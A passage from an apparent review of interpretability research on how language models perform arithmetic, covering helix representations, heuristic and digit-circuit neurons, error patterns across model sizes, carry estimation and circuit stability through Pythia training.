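The third step has the weakest support. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model has a helix for each number and later one for the sum, but they could not isolate how it computes the sum's helix from the other two. They suspect that it multiplies sines and cosines. Researchers dispute the same step in the small networks, and a Pizza-like method could also produce a helix for the sum. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behavior than of the other two models', so Llama3.1-8B may add in more than one way.

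### Digit circuits and approximate sums

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models work out the units, tens and hundreds digits in separate groups of MLP neurons. The paper studies Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all represent a number such as 347 as one token, so the tokens don't force these models to treat the digits separately.

They selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished between the possible additions at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then ran a model on one problem and replaced only those neurons' values with their values from another problem. For example, the correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578. If the units neurons are given their values from 261 + 512 = 773, the expected answer is 573, with the first two digits from the original problem and the last from the other.

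In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When the swaps raised the probability of another answer, that answer usually differed from the original only in the intended digit. The digit circuits are therefore fairly specific, but the swaps often failed to override the rest of the model, especially in the 70B model. The addition circuits in Llama 3 8B are also large, taking up an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

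None of these problems involved carrying, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it separately. They copied the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should become 582. In tests of this kind, the answer without the carry, here 572, gained much more probability than the answer with it, so the model seems to handle carries outside these neurons.

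Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to split the task differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced its computation using a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with more interpretable units, called features. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and activate a feature for sums near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but exactly. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

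The second pathway contains a memorized table of single-digit sums, which the model uses for only part of the problem. It uses the same entry for 6 and 9 in 36 + 59, 136 + 249 and other sums that may never have appeared in its training data. The model also uses this entry outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 and 9 helped it predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

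When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described column addition, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of column addition in the pathways they traced. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence of which mechanism it uses. However, their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among its successes.

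### Whether the accounts conflict

Heuristic neurons could be what a helix looks like one neuron at a time. Suppose a neuron responds to the sum $s$ according to its position on the circle with period 10:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}$$

The neuron responds most strongly when the sum ends in 5, and 81% as strongly when it ends in 4 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons by the prompts with the strongest effects, so they would probably have labeled this one "the result ends in 5", even though its response follows a smooth wave. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 would look like it detects even or odd results, and one with period 100 would look like it detects a range.

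The layers involved also fit this interpretation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristics from layer 17 on, where the answer becomes readable. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that layers 19 to 27 of the same model read the helix for the sum. The two groups may therefore have studied many of the same neurons.

The best direct evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To answer that question, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models place the months on a circle, but the model doesn't find the answer by moving around it.

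Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's vector between prompts. Values copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Values copied from the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". They also tested questions that the model gets wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, where the right sum is 30. In 63% of these tests, the copied values showed that the model had computed the right sum but converted it to the wrong month.

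Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in the MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group also writes to the circle with the same period, where its neurons' contributions add up to an arrow pointing to the sum's position.

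One of these neurons is both a heuristic and part of a circle. In Llama models, a neuron's output is the product of two values. For questions about the time of day, this neuron's first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call each a pattern in one of the inputs. The neuron's output helps place the sum on the circle with period 5.

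This product may also be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, because the Clock algorithm depends on such products. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one value that depended on one input and a second value that depended on the other. But for ordinary sums, both values depended on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the step is less clear.

These results suggest that heuristics do more than read out a helix. The neurons in layer 18 build the circles for the sum, and later neurons presumably read them. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they had to make the circles much larger than normal to change its answers by moving the sum around them. For that reason, Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

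The digit circuits partly fit the same picture. The circle with period 10 encodes the units digit, while larger circles and the straight line encode the size of the number. Haiku's two pathways are divided in a similar way. Baeumel and colleagues examined the strongest neurons in their circuits and found that the units circuit contained a detector of even results and the hundreds circuit contained a detector of results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, although this check was small and informal.

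Their carrying experiment may point to a real disagreement. Haiku seems to pick the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. If a model using this method has an estimate of 578 and the last digit becomes 2, it should answer 582, which is closer than 572. A model that handles digits separately should answer 572, and that kind of answer gained the most probability. But the experiment combined 200 problems, and the two methods predict the same answer for many of them. With a last digit of 5, for example, both give 575. Analyzing only the problems where the predictions differ would be a better test.

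Other results are also hard to fit into a single account. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8, with some of its strongest responses at 192, 288 and 384. None of the circles in the helix has a period of 8. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) trained probes on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct that could read the whole sum and the carries by about layer 19, but could not reliably read the separate digits until around layer 28. If the model assembled its answer from separate digits, we would expect the digits to be readable no later than the sum. This is weak evidence against digit circuits, because probes detect only what is easy to read.

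The heuristics and the helix are probably two descriptions of much of the same addition mechanism, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. This affects how to interpret the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, where some heuristic neurons faded during training while others appeared. If the new neurons wrote to the same circles of the helix as the old ones, the model only re-implemented the mechanism it already had. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure the circles at those checkpoints, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened.

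### Shared representations of numbers

If different models represent numbers in the same way, a more capable model is more likely to extend the circles than to replace them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the result looks neater than it is. Still, vectors for other tokens agreed much less.

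The waves also persist inside the models. Štefánik and colleagues designed probes to read numbers encoded as waves and trained them on ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most layers of six models, the probes identified the number more than 90% of the time. A probe trained on one layer of a small Llama model usually worked on its other layers, except the first and last.

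The researchers then took multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong and moved the internal values toward the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division ones. The test shows that later layers can use a number in this form, even for operations on which the simpler helix did poorly. It doesn't show how the models calculate, because the researchers supplied the right answer.

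*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models that learned only addition, the way numbers were split into tokens determined whether circles emerged. When the answer took several three-digit tokens, the model had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it learned circles. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied with the training procedure. Two models that split numbers differently may therefore add differently for reasons unrelated to their capability.

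Even models with identical number vectors could use different algorithms. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from numbers represented as points on circles, and digit circuits could take their inputs from circles too. The agreement among models makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but so far researchers have closely traced the neurons that build the sum in very few models.

### The same neurons in words and code

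A model might also use one mechanism for "36 + 59" and another for the same sum in a story or a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, found the most important neurons for each format, and kept those that all three formats had in common.

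The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of the later layers preserved nearly all of the correct answer's relative logit. Disabling the shared neurons quickly lowered that logit, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Even so, Llama-3-8B did much better in some formats than in others. It got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved as code or words but not as symbols, and copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

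They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from the values the circuit receives. But the experiment copies values from neurons in the later layers, where the answer is already forming, so some of those values may contain the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the model reads out its answers through the same neurons in every format, but weaker evidence that it reaches them by the same steps.

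The neurons' roles were similar across formats but often not identical. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, and for the other operations 20% to 25% did. Many neurons carry out several heuristics, so a neuron can lose one and keep the rest. On average, the categories overlapped by about 75% between any two formats. Changing the format therefore seems to change what some neurons respond to without bringing in a separate mechanism.

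## Arithmetic in small and large language models compared

Researchers have traced addition mostly in language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. To learn whether larger models do arithmetic differently, they can compare either the errors that models of different sizes make or the mechanisms that produce the answers. Errors are easy to collect, even from models whose weights are secret, but different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

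### Multiplication in seven sizes of one model

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on every multiplication from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. Besides accuracy, Sato measured the zero-error horizon, the largest number $n$ for which a model correctly multiplies every pair of numbers up to $n$. A single error on small numbers makes the horizon low, even if the model is accurate overall.

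| Parameters | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy | Correlation between a problem's frequency and success | Structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 0.20 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% | 0.19 | 76% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% | 0.07 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

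Sato concludes that Qwen2.5 models shift from memorization to algorithmic reasoning as they get larger. This would be a difference between separate networks rather than a change within a single network.

The gaps in a partly memorized table are probably concentrated among larger numbers, because small products are more common in text. The argument from the horizon depends on the gaps being in random places, so that the first one comes early. Errors are concentrated among larger numbers in both the 72-billion-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which Sato believes relies on memory. The larger model made 141 errors on 9,801 problems. If they were scattered at random, about 25 would involve only numbers up to 42, and none did. The smaller model made no errors on numbers up to 20, where random scatter would give about 96. The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt.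 For the 14-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five versions.

### Whether memorization gives way to rules

The correlation with frequency looks like more direct evidence. Sato counted how often each problem appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and computed the rank correlation between that count and whether the model answered correctly. A positive value means the model does better on common problems. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest.

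Much of this fall follows from the rise in accuracy alone. A rank correlation can't reach 1 when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. If a model gets a share $p$ of the problems right, the highest possible value is about

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The correlation reaches this ceiling when every problem the model gets right is more common than every problem it gets wrong. The ceiling is 0.86 at 55% accuracy but only 0.20 at 98.6%, the largest model's accuracy.

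Dividing each correlation by its ceiling removes this effect. Sato does not do this, so the following values are this reference's own calculations from the published figures. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 0.31, 0.27, 0.27, 0.26, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.18. The largest model's value is therefore about three-fifths of the smallest model's, whereas its raw correlation is about one-seventh of the smallest model's.

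The adjusted figures can also be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen problem the model got right is more common than a randomly chosen problem it got wrong. This chance is about 65% for the smallest model and 59% for the largest, where 50% would mean no relationship. These percentages are approximate because the formula assumes that few problems are equally common. The values for the two largest models are also uncertain by about 0.05 because they depend on only about 140 errors each.

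Larger models seem to depend somewhat less on how often a problem appears in text, but they still depend on it. Better performance on common problems is an imperfect sign of memorization. Small products are both common in text and easy to calculate, so a model that followed a rule imperfectly would also do better on common problems.

Sato also looked at how far off the wrong answers were. An error is structured if the answer is off by a multiple of 10, up to 100. The 32-billion-parameter model made such an error when it gave 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. Sato compares structured errors to slips in long multiplication. The share of structured errors rose from 58% to 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, made the same kind of error at the end of its horizon of 126, when it gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414.

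However, if a model chose the last digit at random, at most about 10% of its wrong answers would be structured. The figure is 58% for even the smallest model, so it must have some way to get the last digit without recalling the whole product. A model could also make structured errors without doing long multiplication. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, and a similar mechanism for multiplication would produce structured errors whenever the estimate was slightly off.

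The error counts are also consistent with a single mechanism that becomes more precise in larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, structured errors fell from 2,569 to 127, while all other errors fell from 1,843 to 14. If one mechanism produced increasingly accurate estimates, the wildly wrong answers would disappear first and the near misses would remain, which could explain why the share of structured errors rose.

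Finally, Sato tested whether carrying affects large models more. Sato counted a problem as having a carry if any digit of one number times any digit of the other is at least 10. In a regression on the results of all seven models, accuracy rose with size on both kinds of problem, but less on those with carries. The coefficients imply that between the smallest and largest models, the odds of a right answer rose about 48-fold without a carry and about 22-fold with one. Sato infers that small models recall answers, so the difficulty of the calculation hardly affects them, while large models calculate.

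The smallest model's errors may have another source, though. It answered 1 × 1 with 2, as if the question were about addition, and its horizon rose from 0 to 10 when the prompt told it that it was a calculator. If some of its errors come from misreading the question, those errors would fall on easy and hard problems alike, and carries would appear to matter less. The Qwen2.5 evidence supports a gradual change in what makes a problem hard, but it can't distinguish a new mechanism from a better version of the old one.

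### Errors in long sums

Some frontier models, the most capable of their time, also make a narrow range of errors on long sums. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and give only the answer, using 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and even that version made some errors.

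Two kinds of error accounted for most of the failures. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways, so that 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. For example, failing to carry in 11 + 19 gives an answer in the twenties.

| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries |
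|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

The most common type of error did not depend simply on capability. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. The way a model splits numbers into tokens seems to matter. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter final group, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits the same way, misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit at a time, most often shifted it by one. Models that add in the same way can therefore make different errors because they read numbers differently.

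Close carry errors seem largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it should get a problem with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a 2% error rate, it would have about a 74% chance of getting 15 close carries right. Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with exactly 15 close carries and found that the position of the first carry error often closely matched the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

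Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a more general formula for long, repetitive tasks. They assume that a model runs a correct algorithm with slightly wrong parameters, and that small errors in its attention build up over the length of the task. When the total error crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. The accuracy $a$ on numbers of $c$ digits is then

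$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

where $r$ is a noise rate and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The symbols $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ stand for the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, two standard functions in statistics. When $q$ is 2, the formula reduces to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With a noise rate of 0.001, for example, accuracy would be nearly perfect at 10 digits, 67% at 30 and 10% at 100.

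Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out reasoning before answering. It fit most of the results well. On addition, it fit Flash and R1 but failed completely for Pro, the strongest of the three models. The formula assumes that a model uses the same algorithm at every length, so the researchers suspected that Pro was switching between algorithms. They gave all three models a prompt that never used the word "addition" and told them to turn each number into a list of digits and process the lists step by step. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula too.

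If their explanation is right, a more capable model may have several methods for a familiar task and switch among them, which would make its errors harder to predict from a single mechanism. But the evidence comes from one model on one task, and nobody examined its internal workings. The new prompt also made the model write down every intermediate result, which might have made its errors more regular even if their explanation is wrong.

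### A noisy estimate of the carry

A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, so it has to compute whether the columns to the right will produce a carry before it writes them. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Shape of Addition* that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down to a whole number, which may explain close carry errors.

They call this quantity the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right of the current one, the potential is

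$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 127 + 355 + 418, the tens digits add up to 8 and the units to 20. The potential $\Phi$ at the hundreds column is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the model should carry 1 and write 9. If its estimate of $\Phi$ is 0.98, it will carry nothing and write 8.

If the estimate is off by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, errors should be frequent when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The researchers found this pattern when Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, added three ten-digit numbers. The best fit was a $\sigma$ of about 0.05. With that $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is 50% at a potential of 1, 16% at 0.95 and close to zero at 0.5.

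Wen and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's column sums and its carry potential from the final layer. Combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry seems to be the weaker part of the calculation. In a small intervention, they pushed the final vector toward a higher or lower carry, and the output digit changed accordingly. Cases near a threshold needed a smaller push.

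The same pattern of errors appeared in Qwen3-8B and in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-8B had about the same noise as Qwen3-4B on numbers two digits longer, which suggests that the larger model makes the same kind of estimate more precisely. If so, greater size improved an existing kind of mechanism rather than adding a new one. But the two Qwen models differ in size by only a factor of two. The evidence also comes mostly from probes and the final layer, so it doesn't show which parts of the models compute the estimate.

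This account connects with the errors of frontier models. When a model adds two numbers, a column that totals 9 or 10, including any carry it receives, gives a potential from 0.9 to just under 1.1, close to the threshold at 1, where noise causes the most errors. Unlike the simple coin-flip model, the noise account predicts that a column total of 9 will cause more errors when the column to its right is also close to carrying, because the potential is then nearer to 1. Sorting errors on close carries by the digits farther to the right would test this, even in models whose internals researchers can't inspect.

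### Numbers of different lengths

A single model may also use different parts for sums of different lengths. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on sums with every combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. For each combination, they used activation patching to measure how much each attention head contributed to the right answer.

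The important heads fell into three groups. When both numbers had the same length, most were in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, they were concentrated in early and late layers, and which heads mattered depended on which number was longer. For the remaining combinations, they were spread across the network and included many heads from the other two groups. Sun and colleagues call the sharp changes between groups algorithmic phase transitions.

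The evidence doesn't fully support that name, because the researchers patched only the attention heads, assuming that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, attention heads brought the numbers together and MLPs computed the answer. Changing the length of a number moves its digits to different places in the text, so the model may need different heads to collect them even if it then adds them in the same way. The experiment shows that different heads matter at different lengths, but not whether the algorithm changes.

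Models also tend to fail on numbers longer than those they trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 could have been following a strange rule, "quus", that matches addition up to that point and gives 5 for anything larger. Past answers alone can't show which rule the person followed. The researchers trained several pretrained models further on addition up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers.

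| Model | Maximum digits in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The largest model failed almost as abruptly as the small ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families and trained on numbers of different lengths. Still, labeling each digit's column helped much more than size did. With the labels, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 0% to 34.2% on numbers three or four digits longer than those it trained on. Much of the failure may therefore come from trouble lining up digits, which would fit the digit-alignment errors that frontier models make.

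Llama-3.2-1B still failed to add longer numbers after extra training improved its internal information about the sum. Before this training, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal states only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The training, designed to make numerical information easier to read, raised this to 84.8%, but accuracy on numbers three or four digits too long for the model rose only from 0% to 0.1%.

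Barman and colleagues also told untuned models to add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, remove those digits and repeat. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Even at five digits, Qwen3-32B carried out every step correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct answers. It must have reached most of the others without following the procedure exactly, so a correct sum is weak evidence that a model used the rule it was given.

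### One method across many models

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of the parts that models use for arithmetic. It covers 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and compares problems written in digits, such as 44 + 22, with the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

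For each model and format, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much every MLP neuron contributed to the model's answer, and kept the top 1%. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching that estimates the effect of swapping each value without making every swap. They then divided the number of neurons shared by the digit and word circuits by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. At 0.145, the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 1% for two random sets of this size.

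Models whose circuits overlapped more were also better at problems written in words. The correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result could be due to chance. When a model made little use of its digit circuit on an individual problem written in words, it almost always got the problem wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer.

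This suggests that models become good at arithmetic in words by reusing the parts that already do it in digits, which would extend the existing mechanism to new inputs. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since a better model could have both higher accuracy and more overlap for some other reason. It was also measured across finished models, so it can't show that the digit circuit came first. As de Varda and colleagues point out, their method finds which neurons a model uses but not which algorithm those neurons carry out.

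Studies that look more closely at what the neurons do cover fewer model sizes. Naganna and colleagues found the same general pattern of shared heuristic neurons in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in Llama3-70B as well as in smaller models. For tasks other than arithmetic, Venkatesh reports in *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) that the design of the attention layers has a greater effect than model size on how concentrated circuits are. None of these studies follows the steps of a calculation through a model family with as wide a range of sizes as Qwen2.5, whose largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest.

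That model family would be good for testing whether memorization gives way to rules. Researchers could find the neurons that contribute most to the correct answer to a multiplication problem in the smallest and largest models, then check which other problems activate them. If the smallest model recalls memorized products, many of these neurons should respond to only one problem or a few unrelated ones, and disabling them should not affect its answers to similar problems. If its neurons already respond to last digits and numerical ranges, as the heuristic neurons in Llama do, the largest model more likely has a finer version of the same mechanism.

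## Circuits followed through training and across model sizes

Researchers have traced circuits for a few tasks other than arithmetic at many checkpoints or in models of several sizes. Most of these studies suggest that learned mechanisms persist rather than being replaced. But researchers often judge persistence by how similar the circuits look, and newer work shows that a single unchanged network can yield very different circuits for the same task.

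The most detailed evidence comes from the Pythia language models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training runs of 300 billion tokens in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that small models can learn.

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" |
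| Gendered pronoun | "Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Greater than | "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" | Any ending above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much every connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

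### When the parts appear

Models of different sizes learned each task, and developed the attention heads behind it, after similar amounts of text. Induction heads, which do the copying in the "Dursley" circuit, emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. The greater-than ability appeared immediately afterward. Successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the indirect object task or just before.

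Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect object task fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues measured only performance in the two largest models, because finding their circuits would have taken too much computation. On each task, all but the smallest model ended training with about the same performance.

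### Other heads take over the same steps

The heads in a circuit kept changing after the model had learned the task. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role toward the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of that role. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

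To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished models solve the indirect object task:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. In the models larger than Pythia-160M, heads that look for duplicate tokens help with this.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" and toward "Mary".
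3. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

They then tested each step with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a value only along a chosen route through the network. The score for a step is the share of the total effect that comes from the expected kind of head. For example, if disabling every head that feeds the name movers lowers Mary's lead over John by 2, and disabling only the inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, the second step scores 60%.

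The scores barely changed between the circuit's formation and the end of training in any of the models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint by their function, so the scores track functions rather than particular heads. When a head stopped acting as a name mover and the score held steady, other heads were performing that function.

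This is re-implementation, but it could easily look like replacement if researchers ablate only the original head, because disabling head 6 in layer 4 should impair performance at 10 billion tokens and have little or no effect at 100 billion.

The evidence has gaps, though. The scores begin only once every kind of head is present, so they can't show whether the model used a different method earlier. The study of arithmetic heuristics across Pythia's checkpoints has the same limitation. When a step scores 50%, unclassified heads account for the other half of its effect, and some of them could be carrying out a second method. Tigges and colleagues also tested the algorithm's stability on only one of their four tasks. For the other three, they compared only which parts belonged to the circuit, and the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. They think that harder tasks, which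 allow a wider range of algorithms, may well show different trends.

### A correction that small models lack

Larger models seem to complete logical syllogisms using a step that smaller ones lack. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted an answer as right if "C" had a higher logit than "B".

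They first traced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. Some of its heads detect that "A are" has occurred before and push the model to repeat the first premise, which would give the wrong answer, "B". Induction heads detect that "B" has appeared twice, and a head in layer 11 then suppresses it. Later heads move "C" to the end of the prompt. Disabling the heads in this circuit lowered performance, and keeping only those heads fully restored it. The circuit suppresses the repeated "B" much as the circuit for the indirect object task suppresses "John".

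Kim and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in other models.

| Model | Accuracy with letters | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19% | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | Like GPT-2 Medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | Like GPT-2 Medium |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | Like GPT-2 Medium |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | Suppression at the last token |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | Suppression at the last token |

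In Pythia, the circuit appears somewhere between 160 and 410 million parameters. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million, also lacked a working version. Pythia-160M's score of 0% would be expected if the model repeats the first premise and has no mechanism to correct that. If it does answer this way, the larger models have the same tendency plus a step that overrides it. This would be comparable to extending a learned mechanism, although the networks were trained separately. But Kim and colleagues did not identify a mechanism in the smallest models, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

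The pattern doesn't guarantee the ability, since Pythia-1B has the suppression and still prefers the wrong letter 70% of the time. Size also seems to complicate the circuit. In larger GPT-2 models, the heads' contributions were harder to separate, and the largest model did worse with letters but better with real words. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge increasingly interferes with the logic.

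GPT-2 Medium had nearly the same activation patterns after further training on argumentative texts, so in this case the training left the mechanism largely unchanged.

### Differences between model families

Qwen's variant of the syllogism circuit suggests that a model's family can matter as much as its size. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, using questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and six models that answered at least 98% of them correctly.

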